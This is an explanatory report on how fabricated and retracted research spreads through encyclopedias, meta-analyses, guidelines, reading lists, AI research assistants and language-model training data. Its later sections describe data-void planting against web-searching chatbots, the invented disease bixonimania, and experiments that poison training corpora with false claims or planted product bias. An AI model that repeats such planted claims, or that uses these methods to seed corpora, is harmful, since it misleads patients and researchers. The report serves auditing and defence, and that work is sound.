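These checks work best on sources that look bad, so they are less likely to catch a fabricated paper in a respected journal. *Nature* found in 2005 that Wikipedia's science articles had about four inaccuracies each, compared with three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) describes that comparison as informal and notes that quality involves more than counting errors. *Nature*'s comparison also didn't test how well editors resist planted sources.

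Organised editing of Wikipedia does happen. In 2015 administrators of the English edition blocked 381 accounts that had worked together on paid promotional articles, and deleted 210 articles. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reported that Wikipedia pages in 44 languages contained nearly 2,000 links to a pro-Russian network of news sites. The links alone don't show who added them, since an ordinary editor could have found the sites through a search engine. Small language editions are probably easier targets because a few users can gain control of them.

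### AI-written articles on Wikipedia

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimates that 4.36% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated text. The study used two detectors, each set to flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles and Binoculars flagged 96, with 45 in common. The 4.36% estimate matches the 5.36% that GPTZero flagged, minus one percentage point for false alarms.

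The overlap gives a rough idea of how many articles both detectors missed. If about 29 flags from each detector (1% of the articles) were false alarms, GPTZero had 127 real detections and Binoculars had 67. GPTZero found 45 of Binoculars' 67, or 67%. If it also found 67% of all AI-written articles, there were about 190 of them (127 ÷ 0.67), or 6.5% of the articles. The true share could be higher, because both detectors probably catch the same easy cases. It has probably also changed since 2024 because models have improved and rules have become stricter.

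The flagged articles had fewer references and fewer links to the rest of Wikipedia than other new articles. Volunteers can check both without a detector.

Since August 2025, administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed AI text, such as a chatbot's reply to its user or references to works that don't exist. In March 2026 its editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use the models to copyedit their own text or to translate, provided they check the result. The ban is hard to enforce against someone who removes the obvious signs of AI text.

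### How long retracted papers stay on Wikipedia

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found that 538 of the roughly 1.6 million papers cited on Wikipedia had been retracted, or about one in 3,000. Using a different data source, they traced 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers through the histories of 900 English pages to see what happens to such citations.

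For 28.4% of the citations of retracted papers, the editor who added the citation mentioned the retraction in the text. Editors added 51.5% before the retraction and 20.1% after it without a warning. These last two groups needed correction, and half of them still hadn't received it after 3.68 years, counted from when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. The papers had typically been in print for more than five years before their retraction, so readers could have come across the claims for much longer than 3.68 years.

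The delay depends on what counts as a correction. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if editors had removed it or put a warning in the text. A program called RetractionBot usually adds its notice to the reference list, where fewer readers will see it, so the notice alone didn't count. Editors corrected citations sooner once the bot had flagged them. They took longer when the cited paper had many academic citations, so an error may last longest when it comes from a paper that seems authoritative.

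### How Grokipedia differs

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched in October 2025 with almost 900,000 English pages. Nearly all of them share a title with a Wikipedia page. Grokipedia's language model copied some Wikipedia pages and rewrote others. Hadad, Loru and colleagues found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) that the model was more likely to rewrite pages with many references or recent disputes between editors. A page on a scientific controversy is therefore more likely to have been rewritten than one on an ordinary topic. Rewriting rarely changed the overall story. In the subjects the researchers compared, mostly politics and conspiracy theories, the same actors had largely the same relations to one another.

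The two encyclopedias' sources differed more. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) sorted almost 600,000 citations by type. Academic sources made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia relied more on company websites, government pages, other reference works and advocacy sources.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the sources cited by Wikipedia and Grokipedia, using ratings from Wikipedia's editors. Wikipedia cited 4.4 generally reliable sources for each generally unreliable one, whereas Grokipedia cited 1.4. Grokipedia cited at least one blacklisted source in 5.5% of its articles, nine times the share on Wikipedia. The comparison favours Wikipedia, because its editors remove links to sources they rate badly. The ratios also leave out most citations, which were to unrated sources. But many of Grokipedia's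 pages were copied from Wikipedia, so the gap is probably wider for the pages the model rewrote. These figures come from Grokipedia's early months and may not describe it now.

Grokipedia also handles corrections differently from Wikipedia. Users can propose an edit, but a language model decides whether to accept it and explains its decision. Someone who finds an argument that persuades the model could try it on many pages, whereas a bad edit that gets past one Wikipedia volunteer may still be caught by another. Hadad and colleagues studied which pages people tried to edit in late 2025, not how often the model accepted false claims, so their results don't establish whether it is easier or harder to fool than Wikipedia's editors. Suspect claims are harder to trace on Grokipedia, because it doesn't show how the model chose its sources or settled disagreements. Developers who train models on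 either encyclopedia will also be training them on its mistakes.

### Papers from the Pharmakon network

The Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, the authorship-for-sale network that McIntosh studied, appeared on papers as an affiliation or funder between 2019 and 2022, although investigators found no real organisation behind it. Clinical guidelines cited 12 of nearly 2,000 papers from the network. Patents cited far more, but applicants and examiners often list papers as background, so a citation doesn't mean the invention depended on the paper.

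It isn't clear how many of these papers involved a sale. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports that at least one author of each paper listed the network as an affiliation. But when McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre searched the full text of papers for the network's name in *Beyond Retractions* (2026), they found only 140 items, and kept 120 after excluding retraction notices and the like. The larger collection may include other papers by the same authors, many of which could be genuine. In that case, the 12 guideline citations would be weak evidence about sold papers. Checking whether those 12 papers name the network would take an afternoon.

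The 120 papers appeared in established journals, which helps explain how they could reach people who write summaries. Half of them had at least 41 citations, and five had none. By late 2025, journals had retracted three papers that mentioned the network. A guideline panel that relied on retraction notices would have accepted nearly all of the 120.

Exposure in 2022 seems to have had little effect on the authors' careers. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced, more than 90% kept publishing and 23% were linked to a grant. Some may not have known that anyone was selling places on the papers.

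### What happens when reviewers remove retracted trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, usually as part of a systematic review. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how much retracted trials had distorted such estimates. For their project, VITALITY, they started with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. They reproduced 3,902 of the original meta-analyses, then repeated each one without the retracted trials.

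| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The estimate pointed the other way | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

The shares take into account that many of the meta-analyses came from the same reviews or used the same trials. They apply only to meta-analyses that included a retracted trial, so they don't mean that 16% of all medical evidence is wrong. A smaller study found a similar problem. CRESS, a French research centre, says its staff removed the retracted studies from 166 meta-analyses, taken from reviews in leading medical journals, and recalculated the results. Statistical significance changed in 18 of the meta-analyses, about one in ten, according to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors.

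In the VITALITY data, the odds that a meta-analysis's estimate changed direction were 2.6 times as high with ten trials as with 20 or more. Estimates of harm changed direction more often than estimates of benefit (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because side effects are rare and fewer trials report them. This difference is a reason to check safety claims with particular care.

Many of the reviewers could have avoided the problem, since 38% of the reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. But checking for retractions isn't enough, because many fabricated papers are never retracted. Only 172 of the 1,330 trials had a retraction that mentioned a paper mill, and Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research* reports that 97% of 712 problematic genetics papers remained uncorrected.

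### How one fabricated trial changes a pooled estimate

Suppose three genuine trials and one fabricated one test the supplement from the first section. Each reports how many days sooner patients recovered, with a standard error that measures how uncertain the result is. The simplest meta-analysis weights each trial by

weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

| Trial | Days saved | Standard error | Weight |
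|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Fabricated | 1.0 | 0.25 | 16 |

The pooled estimate is the weighted average, and its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight. With all four trials,

estimate = (4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 + 16 × 1.0) ÷ 25 = 0.70 days

The standard error is 1 ÷ √25 = 0.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 to 1.10 days, and the supplement seems to work. Without the fabricated trial, the estimate is 1.6 ÷ 9 = 0.18 days and the interval runs from −0.48 to 0.83, so there is no good evidence of a benefit.

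The fabricated trial reports a plausible effect, but it dominates the pooled estimate because its small standard error gives it 64% of the weight. A forger can make the standard error small by inventing more patients, which takes no extra work.

Many reviewers instead use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between trials and so gives large trials less weight. With all four trials, a standard version gives an estimate of 0.55 days, with an interval from −0.04 to 1.15 that just includes zero. This offers some protection against a false conclusion, but the estimate is still three times what it should be.

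A reviewer can look for this kind of dependence by leaving out one trial at a time. If A, B or C is dropped from the first calculation, the estimate is between 0.72 and 0.88 days and still significant. Only dropping the fabricated trial changes the conclusion. A genuine trial of the same size would have the same influence, so the test can't identify a fake, but it does show which trial to examine first.

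### An audit for guideline panels and editors

A panel can't investigate every paper in a long reference list. It can start from the recommendations and work back to the few trials that matter:

1. For each recommendation, write down the result it depends on. If that result comes from a review, list the trials behind it.
2. Confirm that each trial report exists and look for a retraction or expression of concern, on the journal's website and in the Retraction Watch database. Check again just before publication.
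3. Recalculate the estimate without any retracted trials, then leave out the remaining trials one at a time.
4. Examine the trials that change the result. Compare each report with its registration, check that the hospital could have recruited so many patients in the time, and ask the authors for the data on individual patients.
5. Recalculate once more without the trials that still look suspect, and publish both estimates with the reasons.
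6. Ask whether the panel would make the same recommendation from the new estimate. If not, change it and tell the authors of any review that included the trial.

Missing registration is weak evidence against an old trial. In the VITALITY data, 96% of the retracted trials published up to 2010 had no registration, compared with 74% of later ones, but the study didn't include honest trials from the same years for comparison. Authors may also have good reasons for refusing to share patient data, such as privacy law. A panel should describe such a trial as unverified. It can leave the trial out of the main estimate without concluding that it was fraudulent. The Cochrane Collaboration has a policy of excluding suspect studies, according to Live Science.

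The last step of the audit matters because many citations have no effect on the advice. Xu, Fan and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from reviews with badly distorted results. One of the reviews compared droperidol with granisetron for nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, patients given droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick. When the researchers removed the retracted trials, only three remained and the difference disappeared. A 2014 anaesthesia guideline cited the review but didn't use that result, so losing it wouldn't have changed the guideline's recommendation.

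The same guideline said the safety of anti-nausea drugs was well established, partly on the basis of meta-analyses. The review's estimate of how often droperidol caused dizziness came from eight trials, all of which journals later retracted. Other evidence may still support the guideline's claim, but the panel would need to identify it.

Correcting the numbers behind a guideline doesn't always settle what it should recommend. A 2019 guideline advised against offering letrozole alone to couples with unexplained infertility, because it was no better than an older drug, clomiphene. One meta-analysis behind it compared how many large follicles, which release eggs, women developed on each drug. Removing one retracted trial changed the result from 0.40 fewer follicles with letrozole, with a wide margin of error, to 0.20 more, with a narrow one. But more follicles don't necessarily lead to more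 births and can result in more twins, so the panel would have to look at births before it changed the recommendation.

*Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* describes a study by Alison Avenell and colleagues of a group of trials affected by misconduct, which 68 reviews, guidelines and later trials had cited by 2016. The researchers judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 13 of these publications, and they were unsure about another eight. By 2018, only one had been reassessed by its authors and corrected in print. In a later project, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues wrote to authors and editors whose reviews and guidelines had cited 27 retracted trials, which is more likely to get a response than waiting for them to notice.

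An encyclopedia editor can use a shorter version of the audit. After finding a suspect source, the editor removes it and checks whether the remaining sources support the sentence that cites it. If they don't, the editor should delete the sentence or add a warning. In either case, the page history shows which account added the source, and the other pages that account edited are worth checking.

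## Checking course reading lists and AI research assistants

Students often rely on course reading lists before they can judge a field's papers for themselves, but these lists rarely have a record of changes like Wikipedia's page histories. Lecturers and students now also ask AI research assistants what to read, and an assistant can suggest a work that no specialist has checked.

### How lecturers make and copy reading lists

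Lecturers usually start a reading list from last year's version, a colleague's list or the further reading in a textbook, and replace a few items. So if 50 universities assign the same paper, far fewer than 50 people may have decided that it was worth reading.

Copying also makes lists slower to change than citation counts. Most courses run once a year, so lecturers usually revise their lists at most once a year. If a lecturer replaces a random tenth of the works each year, 59% of them (0.9^5) are still there after five years, and a work stays for ten years on average. Slow turnover helps keep out a paper that someone is promoting, but it also keeps a retracted paper on the list until somebody checks.

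Open Syllabus, a non-profit organisation, has collected millions of syllabi, largely from public university web pages, and counts how often each work appears. The counts can show whether a work is being assigned more or less often over time. An investigator should count each course once, because a syllabus posted eight years in a row would otherwise count eight times. The collection misses syllabi that universities keep behind a login. The counts also don't show why a lecturer chose a work, which could be on the list as an example of bad research. Open Syllabus identifies works by matching the text of syllabi against catalogues of known titles, so anyone looking for invented works has to read the syllabi.

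Nobody appears to have documented a deliberate attempt to plant works in course reading lists. The risk is an inference from how lecturers copy lists and how AI systems choose sources. The best-known list with invented works was an accident outside universities. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books did not exist, because a freelance writer had used AI and not checked the result. Students would probably complain if they couldn't find the books on a course list, but they would be much less likely to notice that a real paper on it was worthless.

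### Which papers language models choose

An assistant that suggests only real works can still narrow what people read. According to *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), Algaba and colleagues found in 2025 that language models generating references reproduce human citation patterns with an even stronger bias towards highly cited work.

Hiding the citation counts doesn't remove the imbalance, as the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues described earlier shows. Each of its 120 papers appeared in about 30 of the random panels. If a model picked ten of a panel's 30 papers at random each time, its chance of never picking a given paper would be (2/3)^30, or about 1 in 190,000. Yet every model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. For one model, GPT-5 mini, the papers' content explained about 90% of the variation in its preferences. The models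 may have recognised better papers, but human experts should then probably have favoured them too.

Asking several models for suggestions removes only part of the excess concentration. The best mixture of the eleven models still had 55% of it. A lecturer may do better to ask for a long list and shorten it by hand. In trial runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were no different from random selection. Switching to a stronger model probably won't help, since the lightest and oldest models in the experiment came closest to choosing at random.

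Eight of the models also went through repeated rounds in which the papers they wrote were added to the pool. By the last round, real papers made up 120 of the 1,440 available, or 8.3%, and received 15.6% of the citations. The models still favoured real papers, but the generated papers received most of the citations because there were so many of them. The experiment covered one machine learning topic and gave the models the papers to choose from, so it doesn't show what an assistant would find by searching.

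AI research assistants often have access to author names, journals and citation counts. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* describes a way to test how much this metadata affects their recommendations. In 15,000 runs with three models, the researchers paired one paper's content with the metadata of each of ten candidates in turn. Because the content stays the same, a consistent change in the recommendations must come from the metadata. A library could run the same test before it pays for an assistant.

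Author names can also affect which papers an AI model chooses. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) found that GPT-4o chose papers by men too often, even when those papers were in the minority, while Claude models mostly favoured whichever gender was more common among the candidates. Simple instructions in the prompt reduced the bias only slightly, so hiding the names is probably a better remedy.

### Whether assistants notice retractions

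A model that answers from its training data may describe a paper without mentioning that it was retracted. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors.

Retrieval can solve this problem only if the operator supplies retraction data. In the same year, *MIT Technology Review* asked four research assistants questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. After Consensus began adding retraction data to its search engine, it cited five. These products have since changed, so the figures are a poor guide to choosing one now. Anyone choosing an assistant can repeat the test with papers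 from their own field, including some retracted in the past month, to see how quickly new retraction data reach it.

### An invented disease

In April 2026 *Nature* reported on an experiment in which a team invented a disease and several chatbots treated it as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how information gets from the web into a language model. Her team named the disease "bixonimania" and claimed that it turned people's eyelids pink after exposure to blue light. In 2024 they published two posts about it on the blogging site Medium, the first in mid-March, and two preprints on the server Preprints.org, on 26 April and 6 May. She said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the team had consulted doctors and patients to limit any harm.

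The preprints contained obvious warnings. The results section of *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) claims 92% accuracy in detecting the disease and adds that "this entire paper is made up". *Bixonimania* (2024) describes a trial of "fifty made-up individuals" with funding from the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and his supposed university does not exist. A specialist would also have noticed that the "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which run from green to red, and that some participants had skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI. Six of the 19 references in the two preprints were to works about bixonimania, some dated before the team invented it.

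By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some questions named the disease, but others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described just the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives.

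The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024 *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis or POM. In one sentence, the paper called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint. The reviewers let this pass even though the preprint's title, printed in the reference list, ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design".

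*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. The notice mentioned "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease", as quoted by Tangermann in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Another of the three may be a paper on the concept of stress, which the article cites for a sign of thyroid disease. The article's results don't depend on the sentence about bixonimania, so a correction might have been enough under the milder rule for fake references described earlier. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content".

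Journals can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen, one week after Retraction Watch (2025) wrote about it. Outside investigators believed the report's images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition of the same name.

### Whether retrieval or training explains the answers

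Copilot can search the web, and the timing suggests that it found the blog that way. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, about four weeks after the first blog post and 13 days before the first preprint. The preprints therefore can't have caused the answer, and four weeks is very little time to collect text, train a model on it and release the model. The exact date is somewhat uncertain because KevinMD also mistakes the March blog post for a paper.

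A case from February 2026 shows that retrieval alone can lead AI assistants to repeat a false claim. A BBC journalist published a blog post that ranked him first among technology reporters at competitive hot-dog eating, based on a championship that never took place. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026). A day is far too short for the post to have entered a model through training.

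Osmanovic Thunström designed her experiment with model training in mind, expecting the posts to reach Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use in their training data. Models released in 2025 or 2026 may have learned about bixonimania that way. To find out, someone would have to ask one of these models about it with search switched off.

The user's question may also have supplied part of the answer. A user who asks for a treatment for bixonimania implies that the disease exists, and one who mentions pink eyelids and blue light has already given most of the description. A good control would be to ask about a second invented disease that nobody has posted anything about. If a chatbot describes that one just as confidently, the planted pages may not be the cause of its answers about bixonimania.

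Osmanovic Thunström also thinks the *Cureus* article made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, since an assistant may rank a peer-reviewed journal above a blog. Testing it would require comparing answers to the same questions from before and after the article was published.

### Why an empty topic is easy to fill

Researchers call a subject on which little or nothing reliable exists online a data void. If a search found every document on a subject and gave each the same weight, the planted share would be

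planted share = planted documents ÷ (planted documents + genuine documents)

In May 2024, all four documents about bixonimania were planted, so the planted share was 100%. For dark circles in general, Banchhor and colleagues mention roughly 100 indexed articles. Adding four planted papers to those would make the planted share 4 ÷ 104, or about 4%. Search engine rankings make the difference larger, because a planted paper on dark circles has to outrank established ones to be seen at all. The same competition explains why the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis first when they were given only symptoms.

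In an ordinary list of search results, a reader might notice that everything about bixonimania came from one blog and two odd preprints. A chatbot's fluent summary can hide this and make four documents by one team look like four independent sources.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how often such planting works. They found or created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. In 31% of responses, the assistant used the planted page's content or linked to the page. The rate was 42.3% across pages on established websites and pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to search engines. The remaining pages were on new sites that search engines had to find by themselves, and their rate would be about 8% if each level of visibility had the same number of trials.

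Planted content appeared in 29.6% of responses. The assistants warned users about 26.8% of the planted content that they used or cited, so about 22% of all responses passed it on without a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. Neither did the choice of assistant, although the study was too small to rule out modest effects. The researchers assumed that something had already led users to ask about the planted subject, so the rates don't apply to broad questions such as which supplements are safe for children.

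Newer systems give better answers about bixonimania, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle the next invented disease. Tangermann reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* called the name "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after *Nature* published its report, when searches for the name began to return news stories calling it a hoax. ChatGPT also came to attribute the hot-dog claim to "a single misleading or humorous source", according to Gizmodo's *You can hack ChatGPT to become the world's best anything*, but by then it could link to follow-ups about the experiment.

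Anyone testing an assistant should use a new, harmless fabrication rather than a famous one, and take down the page describing it afterwards. Defenders can also publish accurate information where none exists. If patients start asking about a disease that doesn't exist, a medical society can publish a short page saying so, so that searches return something reliable. An assistant's operator can have it state how many independent groups its answer relies on, and decline to give medical advice that rests on only one.

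### Auditing a reading list

A lecturer or librarian can check a list in four steps:

1. **Existence.** Open each work, or find it in the publisher's or library's catalogue. This matters even when an assistant has chosen from a fixed set of real papers. In Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, up to 1.2% of a model's references were invented. At that rate, a list of 40 works has a 38% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.988^40), if the errors are independent.
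2. **Retraction status.** Look up each paper on the journal's website and in the Retraction Watch database, and check whether the server has withdrawn any preprints. Repeat this before each term.
3. **Independent citation.** Count how many unconnected groups of authors have cited the work, and read what a few of them say about it. A recent paper may have no citations yet, in which case someone who knows the subject should read it.
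4. **Comparison with lists from before 2023.** ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, so older lists are very unlikely to contain a chatbot's suggestions. Departments often keep old versions, and web archives have others.

The comparison shows which works need a closer look. In a list of 40 works, 26 might also be on the older lists, nine might have come out since, and five might be older works that no earlier list included. All 40 need the first two checks, but only the 14 that aren't on the older lists need the third. For the five older works, the lecturer should ask who suggested them and why. There may be a good reason, such as an effort to include neglected authors. A place on an old list doesn't prove that a work is sound, since paper mills were operating long before 2023.

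The second bixonimania preprint would have passed the first two checks if a lecturer had added it to a list in early 2025, because it existed and the server had not yet withdrawn it. The third check would have found one journal article with a single sentence on the disease. The fourth would have found no older list that included the preprint, which is normal for a new paper. But a search for any of the earlier bixonimania studies it cited would have found nothing. Reading as far as the description of the participants would have shown even faster that the study was fake.

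## Working out what false papers do to language models

An operator can quickly remove a planted page from a search index, but a false paper in a training corpus may affect a model for as long as the model is in use. The strength of the effect seems to depend largely on how much true text on the same subject the model also learned from. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained small models on false text, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without one suspect paper and compare the answers.

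### Scholarly text in training corpora

Developers of leading commercial models publish little about their training data, so open corpora are the best guide. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, took 14.4% of its text from PubMed Central, 9.0% from arXiv and 3.1% from PubMed's abstracts. More than a quarter of it was scholarly, not counting any papers from ordinary web pages.

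Newer corpora are much larger and consist mostly of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus, come from the web archive Common Crawl and only 0.067% from Wikipedia. That share probably understates Wikipedia's influence, because many other sites copy its articles and developers may include a trusted source several times, as The Pile did with three copies of English Wikipedia.

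Fabricated papers can easily enter training data through open archives, since developers can download much of PubMed Central and arXiv in bulk, and both normally keep retracted and withdrawn papers. Developers also buy access to papers from publishers. In 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement with Microsoft that included an initial payment of $10 million, and Wiley reported $23 million from a similar deal. The contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a publisher leaves out retracted papers or tells the developer about later retractions.

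### False beliefs, triggers and loss of quality

False or machine-written text can harm a model in three ways. It can give the model a false belief, meaning only that the model outputs a false answer or assigns it a higher probability than the true one. It can install a trigger, a string of characters that sets off hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise seems normal. Or it can make the model worse at writing in general, which may happen when developers train models on the output of earlier models.

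A language model can acquire a false belief without anyone intending it, but a trigger almost always requires intent. News reports often cite evidence about triggers as if it applied to false beliefs. A model's quality can also fall even if every claim in its training text is true.

### Teaching a model one false claim

The best-known medical experiment is by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They replaced 0.001% of the text in a copy of The Pile with false medical articles and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

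The false articles in the lowest-dose test made up only one part in 100,000 of the corpus, but they were all about vaccines. If genuine text about vaccines made up 0.01% of the corpus, the false articles would be about 9% of the training text on the subject. The models were also small by current standards.

Graf and colleagues trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with a small amount of planted text that favoured one company's products over a rival's, such as Boeing's over Airbus's. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time when trained without planted text, 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

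Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example conversations so that it answers questions helpfully, removed most of the effect. At 1.3 billion parameters, a shift of 11 to 19 percentage points shrank to 2 or 3. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift at the highest dose. When the planted text was closer to ordinary prose, no measurable shift remained in the two largest models. This is somewhat reassuring about false papers, which are also prose, but even the largest model was tiny. The planted text also didn't have to overturn an established fact, because the comparison of Boeing and Airbus has no settled answer.

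In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested settled facts, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. They took existing models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on text covering 52 such subjects, varying how much of it was false. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The abstract gives the 55% figure for false shares of 50% and above, but the detailed results support it only from 90%.

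A model's answers often stayed the same for a long stretch of training and then flipped within a few checkpoints, so a developer who tests a model only early in an update could miss the change. The models also gave the false answers to reworded questions and, less reliably, in Russian. But the extra training text covered only the tested facts. A real update would include other text, which might weaken the effect.

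### Which errors training filters out

Random errors in a corpus can partly cancel out. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced what it had read would give each solution 50% of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% when the errors were random, but only about 49% when they all followed one false rule.

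A model can learn a consistent false rule as easily as a true one, but random errors have no pattern to learn. If the same holds for scholarly text, careless mistakes scattered across a literature should do less harm than the same number of papers making the same false claim. However, the mathematics the models learned was very different from scholarly text, and they did favor the truth over one other false rule, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't explain.

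Researchers also disagree about whether obscure facts are easier to change than famous ones. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, found that planted errors caused 54.6% more inaccuracy on obscure subjects than on dominant ones. But Churina and colleagues found that common facts shifted more than specialised ones. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), models were also more likely to start getting popular facts wrong when researchers updated a fact close to them.

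The difference between direct and indirect damage may explain part of the disagreement. The popular facts in the updating study changed as a side effect, and Peng and colleagues likewise found that damage to related concepts was a particular problem for dominant topics. Churina and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile, although they gave the models the same mix of true and false text for every fact, whereas in a real corpus a famous fact has far more true text to counter the false text.

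### Whether a false answer affects anything else

A model may repeat a false sentence without using it. In *Misinformation without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, from 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models rated the false capital above the true one in 95.8–100% of cases.

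The researchers then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions about which of eight cities was the capital, and a fixed program chose a city from the answers. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for matching models trained on true statements. Asking the models directly therefore overstated how far the false claim had spread.

They could also miss damage. At half the dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 facts, but those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one. False training also lowered accuracy in the game by 3 to 26 points overall, partly because models began to choose cities that were neither the true capital nor the planted one. Someone checking a model for a false medical claim should therefore ask it whether the claim is true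 and also give it a task that depends on the claim, such as choosing between treatments for a described patient.

Broad tests are even less useful for this purpose. On 14,042 general knowledge questions, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 points lower than one trained on true capitals. Alber and colleagues' models also passed their standard tests.

Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. Of its 36 answers about the fires, 15 included the claim that people had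 been arrested for arson. The claim appeared in one answer from a model trained on unrelated text and in three from a model trained on corrected posts.

Only seven of those 15 answers contained the number 183. The others gave figures such as 13 or 133, so an auditor who searched for the number would have missed more than half. The wording alone was enough to produce the false claim. When the researchers wrote passages with the correct figure of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson", the model asserted such arrests in 58% of its answers. By analogy, an auditor looking for traces of a fabricated drug trial should search for the claim that the drug works, because a model may not reproduce the trial's exact result. The experiment covered only one claim, and the models were much weaker than current ones. Even the model trained on corrected posts often got the number of charges wrong.

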